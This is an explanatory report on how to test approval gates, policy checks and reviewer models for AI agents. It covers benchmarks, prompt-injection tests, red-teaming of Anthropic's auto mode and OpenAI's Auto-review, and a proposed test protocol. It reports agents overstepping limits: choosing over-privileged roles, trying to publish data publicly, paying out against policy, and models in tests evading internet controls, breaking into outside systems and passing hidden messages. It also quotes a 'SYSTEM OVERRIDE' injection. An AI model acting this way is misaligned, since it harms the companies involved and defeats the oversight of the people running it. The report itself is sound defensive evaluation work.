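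Rare actions that are serious and hard to undo also justify an interruption. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems personally, even with auto mode on. Practitioners say they look hardest at deletions and requests for more privileges, and they are more likely to do so if the agent hasn't just asked them to approve many file searches. Since the testers did poorly even early in a session, human approval should supplement the rules and the reviewer model, which can block the worst actions before anyone has to judge them.

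Most other approval prompts could be removed. Searches and easily reversible edits can run without approval, and routine commands can run in a sandbox. When the danger lies in the details of a shell command, the evidence favours a reviewer model over a tired person.

On the contacts task, this might leave two requests, one for the plan and one for the deletions. Asking about each of the 212 customers separately would take about 28 minutes at the pace of Yan's participants, and the manager would probably stop reading long before the end. But with a single request for all 212, one careless click would approve every deletion. The company could reduce that risk by listing customers with recent orders or unpaid invoices first and having the manager decide on those individually. It could archive the rest and permanently delete them a month later.

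## Testing an agent with checkpoints

A company that has just added a gate to its contacts agent will probably test it by typing "delete every contact in CRM" and watching the run end. Like CUGA's staged demonstrations, this test gives almost no information about how often the gate would fail on other requests.

A short calculation shows how little. Suppose the gate misses a share p of all harmful requests. If the company tries n of them, chosen at random, the gate stops them all with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that would still produce a perfect record at least 5% of the time is

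p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is close to 3/n when n is large. After one blocked request, the miss rate could still be as high as 95%. After 30 it could be about 10%, and after 300 about 1%. The requests in a demonstration aren't random either, because the presenter picks ones that work.

### CUGA's scores on 53 tasks

Besides presenting two demonstrations, Shlomov and colleagues measured how often CUGA completed tasks with and without its policy system. They used two small test sets. OAK has 27 customer service tasks for an insurer, and BPO has 26 back-office tasks.

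| Test set | Agent's model | Solved without policies | Solved with policies | Gain in points | Tokens used, compared with no policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAK | GPT-OSS-120B | 75% | 100% | 25 | 1.5 times |
| OAK | GPT-4.1 | 70% | 96% | 26 | 1.6 times |
| OAK | Claude Opus 4.5 | 81% | 96% | 15 | 1.9 times |
| BPO | GPT-OSS-120B | 49.2% | 82.3% | 33.1 | 1.8 times |
| BPO | GPT-4.1 | 28.5% | 66.2% | 37.7 | 3.3 times |
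| BPO | Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.0% | 68.5% | 18.5 | 1.5 times |

The gains are large and appear with every model. Shlomov and colleagues consider the extra tokens well justified where a single violation could be a compliance breach. But these tests measured task completion, not violations, so they can't show how many breaches the extra tokens prevented.

The comparison also has a weak baseline. The policies contain facts that the agent needs, such as which of its tools return errors, and the agent without policies lacked them. Some of the gain would probably appear if the company pasted the same text into the system prompt. The single agent that Luo and colleagues compared with STAGE had this advantage, so that test was fairer.

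The test sets are small, too. In a single run, one BPO task is worth 3.8 percentage points. By the formula above, an agent that fails about one in ten similar tasks could still get a perfect score on 27 tasks.

### An ablation without a gate

An ablation switches parts of a system on or off to measure what each contributes. Shlomov and colleagues ran one on BPO with GPT-OSS-120B, running each setting three times. CUGA solved 46.2% of tasks with no policies, 71.8% with two and 78.2% with five.

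The paper's appendix lists the result of each task, so readers can trace the gain to individual tasks. Across 78 attempts (26 tasks, three runs each), CUGA passed 25 more with five policies than with none.

| Policy | Type in the appendix | What it tells the model | Extra passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Capability boundaries | Playbook | Which questions no tool can answer, so that it declines them | 15 |
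| 2. Error-prone tools | Tool Guide | Which 19 tools are unreliable | 2, and 2 more shared with policy 1 |
| 3. Multi-API reasoning | Playbook | Which tools to combine for which kind of question | 3 |
| 4. Average or total | Playbook | To divide a total when the user asks for a typical value | 3 |
| 5. Missing ID or unsupported question | Playbook | When asking for an ID number would help | None of its own |

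If the appendix is right to class the first policy as a Playbook and not an Intent Guard, all five are steering policies and the ablation tested no gates. In that case, the results are evidence that good instructions help, but they don't indicate how many harmful actions the Intent Guard or Tool Approval would stop.

These tasks would make a poor test of gates anyway. The tasks described in the appendix are questions about recruitment data, such as how many candidates a vacancy usually attracts, and answering them changes no records. Most of the gain comes from five questions that the agent should have declined but tried to answer without the policy. That improvement is useful for an office assistant, but it is weak evidence about an agent that can delete customer records.

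### Policies written from the test's own failures

For each policy, the appendix lists the failure it addresses and the tasks it fixed. The fourth, for example, addresses a case where a user asked how many candidates "we usually get" and the agent answered 2,913, the total for 40 similar vacancies. The policy requires the agent to divide the total by the number of vacancies, which gives about 73.

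Shlomov and colleagues don't say that they wrote the policies after reading the failures, but the match between the two is hard to explain otherwise. They also don't mention holding out any tasks for the final test.

Chance is unlikely to explain the improvement on these 26 tasks. With five policies, the agent did better on ten tasks and worse on none. If the policies had no effect and each change were equally likely to go either way, ten changes in the same direction would occur about once in 500 tries. But this result doesn't show how the policies would do on other tasks. A company should write policies from its agent's failures, but it then needs to test them on new tasks to find out whether they help in general.

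The policies may also suit one model better than others. Without policies, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Opus 4.5 both scored about 50% on BPO. With policies, GPT-OSS-120B, the model in the ablation, scored almost 14 points higher than Claude Opus 4.5.

With all five policies on, seven tasks still failed in at least one run. In one task, the agent reported on candidates from LinkedIn but left out those from Dice and GitHub. In another, it repeated garbled percentages from a summary tool. Shlomov and colleagues blame one failure on the judge, a language model that gave correct behaviour a score of zero in all three runs.

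The researchers may well be right, in which case the agent's score should be 3.8 points higher. But a judge that fails correct answers may also pass wrong ones, and researchers have less reason to reread answers that passed. The detailed scores hint at this. The agent's accuracy in choosing APIs averaged 73.1%, below the 78.2% of attempts that counted as successes, so it must have passed some tasks without making all the expected calls.

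### Six things to measure

A gate is meant to stop some actions, so task success alone is a poor measure of it. A useful test needs several measures, because it is easy to improve one by making another worse.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What can make it look too good |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per state-changing call | Calls that ran and broke the policy ÷ all state-changing calls that ran | Many harmless changes that dilute a few serious ones |
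| Wrongful refusals | Permitted actions that a check blocked ÷ all permitted actions the agent proposed | A gate that blocks nothing |
| Task success without violation | Tasks solved without breaking a rule ÷ all tasks | An incomplete list of rules |
| Attack success | Attacked runs in which the attacker's goal came about ÷ all attacked runs | Weak attacks, or an agent that does no work |
| Repeated success | Tasks solved in every one of k attempts | Tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing |
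| Cost | Tokens, time and approval requests per solved task | Leaving out the cost of the reviewer model |

Yu and colleagues used the first measure for NOMOS. It should appear next to the number of calls, because their gate also cut the airline agent's changes to a third.

Attack success rates alone can make a defence look better than it is, so a test should also measure how many harmless tasks the agent completes. *AutoDojo* reports a test on DeepSeek-v4-Pro, which resisted more than 90% of standard injection attacks without any defence. Adding a filter called PIGuard reduced the attackers' success to zero, but the share of harmless tasks the agent completed fell from 89.5% to 54.4%.

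No single benchmark covers all six measures, so a company has to combine several or adapt one.

### Customer service under a written policy

τ²-bench, on which both NOMOS and JevAct ran, tests whether an agent can serve a customer within a policy. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, describe its three areas: retail with 115 tasks, airline with 50 and telecom with 114. The agent gets the policy and about a dozen tools, roughly half of which change the database. A second model plays the customer.

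In telecom, the customer has tools as well. The simulated customer can switch a phone's airplane mode on and off or read its status bar, and the agent has to talk them through the repair. Barres and colleagues built these tasks from small parts, each with three kinds of function:

1. An initialisation function creates the problem, for example by switching on airplane mode.
2. A solution function fixes it, here by switching the mode off.
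3. An assertion function checks the final state, such as whether the phone is connected.

A program combines the parts into 2,285 tasks and checks that each task's listed solutions work. The benchmark uses a balanced sample of 114 tasks.

Scoring in the airline and retail tasks relies mainly on the final database and on whether the agent gave the customer the necessary information. This makes results easy to reproduce, but it can hide violations. If an agent changes a booking without asking for the required confirmation, and the customer wanted the change, the final database is still correct. Yu and colleagues therefore had to write their own rules to count violations.

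The simulated customer also makes mistakes, such as departing from its script, and these can cause the agent to fail a task. Barres and colleagues found an error rate of 16% in telecom (6% critical) and 40% in the older retail tasks (12% critical).

Some of the answer keys were wrong, too. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* page lists known faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the benchmark's first version. Some keys expected the agent to cancel flights that the policy forbids it to cancel, according to Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* page, which covers the other 26 tasks. A gate that enforced the policy correctly would have lost points on such tasks. The top-ranked agents score 58.4% on the full set and 83.1% on the clean set.

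Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, released in March 2026, corrected many airline, retail and telecom tasks after outside audits. Anyone comparing published scores should check which version of the benchmark each score comes from.

The same release added a banking area that is closer to how real companies keep their policies. The agent has to find the relevant rules among 698 documents, and some of its tools appear only in those documents. At launch, the best model solved about 25% of the tasks, and 40% when it was given exactly the right documents. At the start of December 2026, Qwen3.8 Max led Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* ranking with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. The best models still fail about half of these tasks, so a gate tested here would often be checking an agent that has misunderstood the policy.

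### Attacks hidden in the data

AgentDojo includes attacks, which τ²-bench lacks. Its first version combined 97 ordinary tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 security cases, according to *AgentDojo* (2024). *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains how a case works. The designers mark places where an outsider's text could naturally appear, such as the body of an email, and the attack goes there. After the run, ordinary code checks the simulated environment to see whether, for example, the agent sent money to the attacker. The benchmark also gives the agent the attacker's goal as a direct request, to test whether the agent can achieve it.

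This produces three figures, which *Heads of Security* (2026) defines. Clean utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the same share when an injection is present. The attack success rate is the share of runs in which the agent completes the attacker's task. A gate is easy to add to such a test. *StepGuard* (2026), for example, places its guard just before the tool runs and measures both utility and attack success.

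Clean utility only roughly measures wrongful refusals. An agent may recover from a refusal by finding another permitted route, and it may fail harmless tasks for reasons unrelated to the gate. The log of blocked calls gives the exact number of wrongful refusals.

A low attack success rate is weak evidence of security if the attacks tested were weak. *AgentDojo* described its own attacks as relatively simple, and researchers still often test with a fixed attack template. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that static tasks and attacks can create a false sense of security. *AutoDojo* found that attacks adapted to the defence work better, even against PIGuard.

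The survey also criticises pass-or-fail scoring. In the banking tests of NOMOS, this scoring missed unrequested payments because they didn't go to the attacker. It therefore makes sense to test a gate by counting every unauthorised change as well as every attack that reached its goal.

The users in AgentDojo's tasks are honest. To test a gate that checks the user's request, such as an Intent Guard, a company needs tasks in which the user asks for something harmful. AgentHarm, which *StepGuard* also uses, has such tasks, including fraud and harassment.

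### Completion and compliance in one score

A company usually wants to know how often the agent finishes the job and stays within the rules in the same run. Separate averages for the two don't show this. If an agent solves 80% of tasks and obeys the policy in 80%, it could be doing both in anywhere from 60% to 80% of tasks.

ST-WebAgentBench, a 2024 benchmark for agents that use websites, has a completion-under-policy score that credits a task only if the agent completes it without breaking any applicable policy. On the contacts task, an agent that merged every duplicate but also deleted one customer without permission would score zero. Five of the benchmark's six authors also worked on CUGA's policy system, but unfortunately Shlomov and colleagues reported plain success rates instead of this score.

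SOPBench, published in October 2026, applies a similar idea to standard operating procedures. The agent passes only if its actions were permissible, it ran the required checks beforehand, and the database ended in the right state.

The closest match to the contacts agent comes from Salesforce, which sells CRM software. Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026), in *CRM-Agent-Bench*, present 555 tasks across nine areas of business. Each task has a contract, a list of checks that may cover the tools the agent must call, the values and order of the calls, its answer, the final records, and anything it must not do or change. The score for a task is

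Y = ∏ c(τ, x)

where τ is the record of the run, x is the final state of the database, and each check c returns 1 or 0. A single failed check makes the product zero.

One recorded run shows why the contract needs so many parts. A customer bought something for $15.50, and the agent ran the checkout twice. Its answer was fine, and it had called the right tools in the right order. Only the check on the records caught the error, because the customer had 310 loyalty points instead of 155.

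Banerjee and colleagues tested sixteen systems in three rounds. The table shows five of them. The last two columns cover only first-round results on the 165 tasks whose contracts contain a prohibition.

| System | Tasks solved, average of three rounds | Tasks solved in all three rounds | Obeyed every prohibition | Met the full contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 85.5% | 78.2% | 92.1% | 72.7% |
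| GPT-5.5 | 82.8% | 74.8% | 92.1% | 67.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.6% | 75.1% | 92.7% | 75.8% |
| Nemotron Super 3 120B | 67.3% | 51.0% | 95.2% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 63.1% | 52.4% | 84.8% | 50.3% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash came first in every round. Claude Opus 5 was close behind with an average of 83.3%, but its first round cost $191 compared with $16 for Gemini.

Across all sixteen systems, the agents obeyed every prohibition in 91.2% of attempts on the 165 tasks but met the full contract in only 66.8%. Nemotron Super 3 120B obeyed the most prohibitions, but it also made the fewest tool calls per task and came fourteenth in the first round. An agent that does less has fewer opportunities to break a rule, so a low violation rate may result more from inactivity than from care in following the rules.

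The contracts have gaps that matter when testing a gate. They protect only the records they name, and just 45 of the 555 tasks protect any. In most tasks, an agent could damage an unrelated customer's record without losing a point. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that two other benchmarks, AppWorld and Microsoft's STATE-Bench, protect unrelated records more broadly.

The contracts also count a forbidden call as a violation even if the tool rejects it, so the same protection could score differently depending on where it runs. A check inside the tool would get no credit for blocking the call, but a gate that stops the call before it reaches the tool might keep it out of the record.

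### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed.

Both come from the same counting argument. Suppose an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a, which is zero when b is larger than a. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k of the n attempts. Of these, C(c, k) contain only successes and C(n − c, k) contain only failures. Therefore

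pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Suppose the contacts agent tries to tidy the same test database three times and succeeds twice. The attempts form three possible pairs. Both attempts succeeded in one pair, so pass^2 is 1/3. Every pair contains at least one success, so pass@2 is 1.

The share of pairs of runs in which both succeed gives an estimate of pass^2 that is right on average, because any two separate attempts both succeed with probability p², where p is the agent's true success rate. Squaring the observed success rate, which here gives (2/3)² = 4/9, overestimates pass^2 by p(1 − p)/n on average, where n is the number of runs. This happens because an unusually good set of runs raises the square by more than an equally bad one lowers it.

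Researchers calculate the measure for each task in a benchmark and then average over the tasks. CUGA's task-by-task results make this possible for the ablation.

| Setting | Average success (pass^1) | Solved in all three runs (pass^3) | Solved at least once (pass@3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policies | 46.2% | 38.5% | 50.0% |
| Two policies | 71.8% | 69.2% | 76.9% |
| Five policies | 78.2% | 73.1% | 80.8% |

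The three columns are close together, so CUGA usually solved a task either every time or never. Another attempt would seldom help. Other agents are much less consistent. In the baseline runs by JevAct's developers, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 99.1% of telecom tasks in at least one of three runs but only 74.6% in all three.

pass@k suits work where someone can pick the best attempt, such as a program that has to pass a set of tests. Nobody can pick the best of three attempts at deleting customers from a live database, so an agent that changes records needs pass^k.

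### A test protocol

The following procedure fits the contacts agent, and most of it would fit any agent with gates.

1. Define the violations. Someone who didn't write the gates should turn the company's policy into scoring rules. Count attempted violations separately from those that went through, since the agent's model affects the first number and the gates reduce the second.

2. Collect the tasks. Include ordinary requests, vague ones such as "tidy up our customer contacts", requests that the policy forbids, and injected instructions. Pair each forbidden request with a permitted one that sounds similar. "Delete every contact" could go with "delete the 14 test contacts I created this morning", so that a gate can't score well by refusing anything with the word "delete".

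3. Set aside unseen tasks before anyone writes a policy. Use the rest to find failures and write policies. Open the unseen set once, after all the policies and settings are final. If the results lead to changes, the next test needs new tasks.

4. Run every configuration below with the same model, tools and time limits, and restore the database before each attempt.

| Configuration | What it helps to measure |
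|---|---|
| The agent with no checkpoints | The starting point |
| The agent with the full policy in its system prompt | How much the information alone helps |
| The agent with every checkpoint | The system the company would use |
| Every checkpoint except one, for each in turn | What that checkpoint adds to the others |
| The agent, with every state-changing call sent back once for no reason | How much a second attempt helps by itself |

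The last row is a placebo, like the one in JevAct's tests.

5. Log which checkpoint stops each action. If the company switches off its Intent Guard and nothing gets worse, the guard may be useless, or Tool Approval may have caught everything it used to catch. The log distinguishes the two. Gates that overlap also need a run with both switched off, because removing either one alone can make both look unnecessary.

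6. Test approval gates with two scripted people, one who approves everything and one who refuses everything. The first reveals what happens when the manager stops reading, and the second how much work the agent can do without approval. Record the number of requests as well. A real manager will fall somewhere in between, and only a test with real people can show where.

7. Repeat each task at least three times and report pass^1 and pass^3. The uncertainty should depend mainly on the number of tasks, because three runs of the same task don't amount to three different tasks. One method is to draw a new set of tasks at random from the old one, allowing repeats, recalculate the result, and do this thousands of times. When Banerjee and colleagues did so, Gemini's first-round lead of 0.9 points over Claude Opus 5 had a 95% interval from −2.5 to +4.3, even with 555 tasks. A company with 50 tasks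 can detect large effects only.

8. Let the attackers adapt. Give a colleague the gates' rules and a few days to get around them, by rewording requests, splitting an action into smaller ones, or using a different tool for the same purpose. Add every success to the development tasks and ask someone else to attack the revised version.

9. Check the graders. Read a sample of passes as well as failures, and repeat part of the test with another model as the simulated user, since that choice can matter as much as it did for JevAct. In Banerjee and colleagues' comparison, changing that model moved average success by 2 points at most, but it changed between 7% and 14% of the individual verdicts. Repeating the test with the same simulated user changed between 5% and 10%.

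10. Choose the acceptable limits before opening the unseen set. The company might accept wrongful refusals of up to 2% of permitted actions, a cost of up to twice the baseline, and no unauthorised deletions in 300 varied attempts. If the agent meets the last limit, the true rate on similar attempts is probably below 1%. For an agent that makes thousands of deletions a year, that could still mean dozens of lost customers, so the company might want a larger test or a recycle bin.

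## From research prototype to product

After an agent passes such tests, a company still has to decide how much real work to give it. In its first pilot of CUGA, IBM let the agent read business data but not change it.

### IBM's pilot in recruitment

IBM Consulting manages recruitment for other companies. Its recruitment staff spend much of their time collecting figures from different systems, for example to find out which job site supplies the candidates who get hired. According to *From Benchmarks to Business Impact*, the recruitment team first built a simple agent on popular patterns such as ReAct, but the agent couldn't handle 13 data services (APIs) from several providers. The team then turned to CUGA.

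Recruiters and analysts have been able to ask CUGA questions since mid-2025. One question was which source of candidates to prioritise for a vacancy. CUGA queried two of the services, combined the results and recommended LinkedIn, listing the queries and calculations behind its answer. Analysts said this saved them 20 to 30 minutes.

The figures from the pilot differ greatly in how much evidence stands behind them.

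| Figure | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 87% | Measured on 26 test questions |
| Valid on the first try | 78% or 79%, compared with 62% for a ReAct agent | Measured |
| Answers with a record of their sources | 95% | Measured |
| Average delay per question | 11.2 seconds | Measured |
| Time an analyst needs for an answer | 2 to 5 minutes instead of 20 | Estimated from simulated work |
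| Saving in development time | Up to 90% | Projected |
| Saving in development cost | Up to 50% | Projected |
| Candidates' enquiries resolved without staff | 35% | Projected |

IBM didn't test the efficiency gains for statistical significance. The comparison with specialised agents, which are built by hand for one job, is even weaker. The paper describes CUGA's accuracy as equal to theirs in one place and as approaching theirs in others, but gives no score for any specialised agent.

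The pilot's strict safeguards were mostly forms of least privilege. All 13 services were read-only and removed or masked personal data. IBM switched off CUGA's web browsing, ran its calculations in a sandbox, and logged every query. The business could also choose where the agent needed a person's approval. Because the agent couldn't delete records, it didn't need a gate on deletion, so the pilot provides almost no evidence about gates. IBM wants to let the agent create and update records later, and named policy compliance and human approval as the next things to evaluate. The agent was still under consideration for production when the paper came out.

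### Are the two 26-task benchmarks the same?

The pilot's test set, which IBM called BPO-TA, has 26 tasks and 13 working tools, as does the BPO benchmark that Shlomov and colleagues later used for CUGA's policy system. Both include questions about hiring funnels, service targets and sources of candidates, and their vacancy numbers have the same format. The second benchmark was very likely developed from the first, though neither paper confirms this, and the later one cites them as separate works.

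Unlike the pilot's benchmark, the later one includes 19 unreliable tools. On this later benchmark, CUGA solved at most 50% of tasks without policies and at most 82.3% with them, which is still below the pilot's 87%. The extra tools, a different model or different scoring could each explain the drop, so comparing the two papers' scores can't measure what the policy system added.

Shlomov and colleagues report no production data for the gates, and nobody outside IBM appears to have published any. IBM's *Now GA* describes a screen for monitoring usage, failures and delays in watsonx Orchestrate, the company's commercial agent platform. Customers can see how their own agents are doing, but a failure rate doesn't distinguish wrongful refusals from broken tools.

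### Auto mode becomes the default

Anthropic moved much faster, launching the reviewer in March 2026 as a research preview for customers on the Team plan. In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, it warned that the reviewer might still allow risky actions and recommended using auto mode in isolated environments.

Five months later, on August 14, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise and API customers still had to switch it on themselves, which gave their administrators time to review the change. On October 22, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow the next week on the same three plans.

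Anthropic's staff use auto mode by default, and the company describes three actions that auto mode stopped there. In one, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full control of the account.

Customers also use auto mode widely. Garner Health made it the default for all 550 employees. At Gusto, a payroll company, about 10% of sessions since mid-May have included at least one refusal. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the reviewer is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. However, the figure doesn't distinguish justified refusals from wrongful ones.

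### Harm in flagged sessions

The best field evidence for auto mode is still Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, in which 6.3% of manual sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. The sessions came from accounts that allow Anthropic to use their data for training and analysis. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm starts at a severity score of 7, which means damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database. The contacts agent's 212 deletions would probably score about 7. Manual sessions did worse at every severity level Anthropic tested.

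Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems also flag. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, of which 60 contain serious harm, and the systems flag all 60. If they flag 1,000 manual sessions in total but 2,500 in auto mode, the rates are 6% and 2.4%, although both modes have the same number of harmful sessions. This could happen if, for example, the systems often flagged sessions in which the reviewer had blocked something. The number of sessions behind each percentage would show whether the modes differed in harm, but Anthropic doesn't give it.

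Users chose their own mode, so people who kept manual approval may have done so for riskier work, which would make auto mode look better than it is. But auto mode sessions tend to run longer, so each has more chances to go wrong. The result fits the view that the reviewer prevents more harm than the average user does, but a company would need to assign modes at random to be sure.

### Outside testers

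Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode for two weeks by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. It gave Anthropic a set of attacks that got through. Anthropic then gave the reviewer more facts, such as whether a code repository is public, and rules on where data may go.

Apollo retested on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The improved reviewer caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Over both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. If the unseen attacks also started at 12%, their new rate would be

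0.12 × 0.5 + 0.88 × 0.02 ≈ 0.078

or about 8%. The improvement therefore seems to carry over to new attacks and isn't just a patch for the ones Apollo handed over. Anthropic warns that 7% isn't the miss rate on ordinary work, because Apollo designed its attacks to find the reviewer's weak points.

Trajectory Labs tested each model with 720 prompt injection attempts, ten in each of 72 scenarios. In real use, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as financial fraud or a leak of sensitive data.

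| Agent | Attacks that succeeded without a reviewer | Attacks that succeeded with a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0% with auto mode |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% with Auto-review |

This result is better evidence of the Claude models' own resistance to attacks than of auto mode's effectiveness, though Anthropic presents it as a win for auto mode. An average of 0.09% over three models is about 2 successes in 2,160 attempts, which left auto mode almost nothing to stop. Codex's safeguards had far more attacks to stop, and auto-review and the sandbox together cut successful attacks from 137 to 42, or by 69%. However, 42 is still far too many for an agent with access to payments.

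Anthropic commissioned the test, which Trajectory Labs ran on versions from July 17. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results. Both agents browsed the web through the same purpose-built tool, which lacked the safeguards in each company's own browser extension. The testers had developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, which was not in the comparison. Repeating an attack adds little information if it either always works or never does, and even if an agent blocks every attack in 72 scenarios, about 4% of similar attacks could still succeed.

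### Auto-review inside OpenAI

OpenAI released Auto-review in late April 2026. A week later, according to Trębacz and colleagues, it accounted for most of the tokens that OpenAI's staff used in Codex's desktop app. Staff had a practical reason to prefer it to manual approval, because a sizeable minority of internal users had allowed every command beginning with "python" to run outside the sandbox. One had set up Codex to always allow a command that starts another Codex session with its checks switched off.

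A week after that post, OpenAI (2026) explained how its security team sets limits around the reviewer. Staff can't turn the sandbox off. A network policy lets Codex reach expected sites, blocks others such as Pastebin, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Codex can inspect a pull request without approval, but rules can block specific dangerous commands or send them for review.

The public version has since become easier to turn on. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a command-line option, added by August, that sends all pending approvals to Auto-review. There is less field evidence on harm for Auto-review than for auto mode. OpenAI's figures from its own use cover approval rates and interruptions, but neither of its two accounts gives a rate of harmful actions in real sessions.

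### Keeping policies up to date

Researchers usually test a gate against a fixed policy, but a company's policies change, and the old versions often remain in shared folders and chat histories.

In one of the tests in *Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan et al., 2026), an AI model called the builder reads more than 10,000 documents and chats from an imaginary airline, only a few of which contain valid rules, and uses them to build a customer service agent. New and edited documents then arrive in five further stages, each changing between three and nine rules, and the builder has to update the agent without a list of the changes.

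Agents that searched the airline's original documents while they worked solved 11 to 13 percentage points fewer tickets when a rule had changed than when it was new. The drop was only 3 to 7 points for agents whose builder had rewritten the rules as notes, a graph or short prompts, because each update replaced the old rule. Even when agents had every rule they needed, the share of tickets they solved fell from about 70% to about 33% if six or more outdated versions were also present.

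A company's gates need the same upkeep. Suppose the sales department decides to keep inactive customers' records for three years instead of two. A gate compiled from the old policy will keep allowing deletions after two years until someone updates it. NOMOS stores the source sentence with each rule, which would help to find the rule to change, but someone still has to notice that the policy changed.

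Policies also have gaps. In a smaller test, Devanathan and colleagues deleted the policy sentence that names the team responsible for exporting audit logs. The agent should have left the field alone or asked a person. Agents from six of the seven builders failed every such ticket. They assigned the work to a team that appeared only in a retired note and assured the customer that it was on its way.

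Even an up-to-date rule doesn't help much if the agent can ignore it. When customers who weren't entitled to a payout politely asked for an exception, about nine in ten agents paid, including agents that had the correct rule. Yet none paid when a ticket contained a crude injection beginning "SYSTEM OVERRIDE". Most builders had left the refund tools unguarded and relied on the model's judgement. Most of the few agents that refused were designed to work through a checklist of conditions first. This is some of the clearest evidence that a company should gate payments rather than rely only on a rule in the prompt.

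Agents also acted too early. When customers gave a wrong detail and corrected it in their next message, agents solved less than half as many tickets as with a plain, cooperative customer. Many had changed the record or paid out before the correction arrived. Devanathan and colleagues recommend requiring explicit confirmation before any state-changing call, as the airline policy in τ²-bench does.

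They ran each combination of builder and design once. All the finished agents used the same model, and another model might resist polite pressure better. Their failure counts cover whole agents, so they don't show how often a compiled gate would be out of date.

### Who controls the settings

A prototype usually has one set of policies and one person in charge of them. In a company, administrators, managers and individual employees may all want to change what the agent can do.

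Anthropic lets administrators fix the default mode for the whole organisation, turn auto mode off, and add their own hard denials. A user can still carry out a denied action by leaving auto mode or running the command personally, so the company also needs ordinary access controls on the CRM.

In Codex, a company can replace the part of the reviewer's policy that deals with the company's own circumstances. Individual users can write a policy too, but the company's takes precedence. If too many routine requests reach the reviewer, OpenAI advises companies to adjust the sandbox first, for instance by adding one specific folder or permitting one exact command. Making the reviewer more permissive would also make it more likely to approve requests that only look routine.

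### Delay and cost

Each review uses tokens and takes time. Since August, Anthropic has not charged customers on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for auto mode's reviewer, which it says uses a small number of extra tokens per call. In a post on OpenAI's community forum titled *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, a customer asked what was causing so many reviews and whether they counted towards paid limits.

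Neither company stated the length of the delay in its announcement. This omission matters less for a coding agent that works overnight than for an agent that talks to customers, who would notice a few extra seconds before every change.

### Records for later

When something goes wrong, the company has to find out what the agent did and which checks it passed. Codex can send a log of the user's prompts, approval decisions, tool results and blocked network requests to the company's own systems. At OpenAI, a security alert about Codex goes to another AI agent, which uses these logs to judge whether the event was expected, an honest mistake or a real threat. Its analysis then goes to the security team.

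Even a complete log can be hard to connect to the damage. If the sales manager discovers in March that a customer's record is missing, someone has to find the session that deleted it, perhaps from January. In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026) propose a signed record that links every session to its outcome.

1. Software outside the agent's reach records each session, including prompts, tool calls and results.
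2. When the work ends in a code change, the software calculates a digital fingerprint of each log.
3. It writes a statement that names the change, the fingerprints, the models and tools involved, and the person responsible, and signs it.
4. Before the change goes live, a gate checks the signature and the fingerprints and applies the company's policies to the record. If the record is missing or someone has altered a log, the gate blocks the change.

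For the contacts agent, the outcome could be a numbered clean-up job instead of a code change. The gate would have to run before the agent deletes anything, because a record signed afterwards can only help explain the deletions, not prevent them.

A valid signature proves only that nobody changed the record after signing. The record may still be false or incomplete, and a session the software never captured has no record. Kainan and Hershman describe a design but don't report it in operation. Both work for JFrog, which sells software for storing and releasing code, so they have a commercial interest in the idea.

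Some companies will soon have a legal reason to keep such logs. Kainan and Hershman describe the European Union's rules for high-risk AI systems, which require automatic logs and effective human oversight. Providers must generally keep the logs for at least six months. The duties apply from December 2027 for one large group of systems, including many used in recruitment. The rules don't specify a format for recording an agent's sessions.

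### Actions that never reach a check

A product has more paths to the outside world than a prototype, and each one needs its own check. When Codex needs approval to operate other apps on the user's computer, for example, the request still goes to the user rather than to Auto-review. IBM avoided the problem in its pilot by switching the browser off.

An agent may also find a path that nobody planned for. Kainan and Hershman recount that in July 2026, OpenAI models in internal cybersecurity tests got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used an internal store for software packages to exchange messages they weren't supposed to share. Access to that store presumably looked harmless to whoever set up the tests. A reviewer that examined only requests to leave the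 sandbox could have missed those messages.

### What official guidance asks for

In January 2026, Singapore's government launched guidance for companies that use agents. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a notice from the digital ministry, MDDI, calls it the first comprehensive guide of its kind. The current version, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from the media and technology regulator, IMDA, advises companies to require a person's approval in four situations.

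| Situation | IMDA's example | On the contacts task |
|---|---|---|
| High stakes | Editing sensitive data | Changing a customer's payment details |
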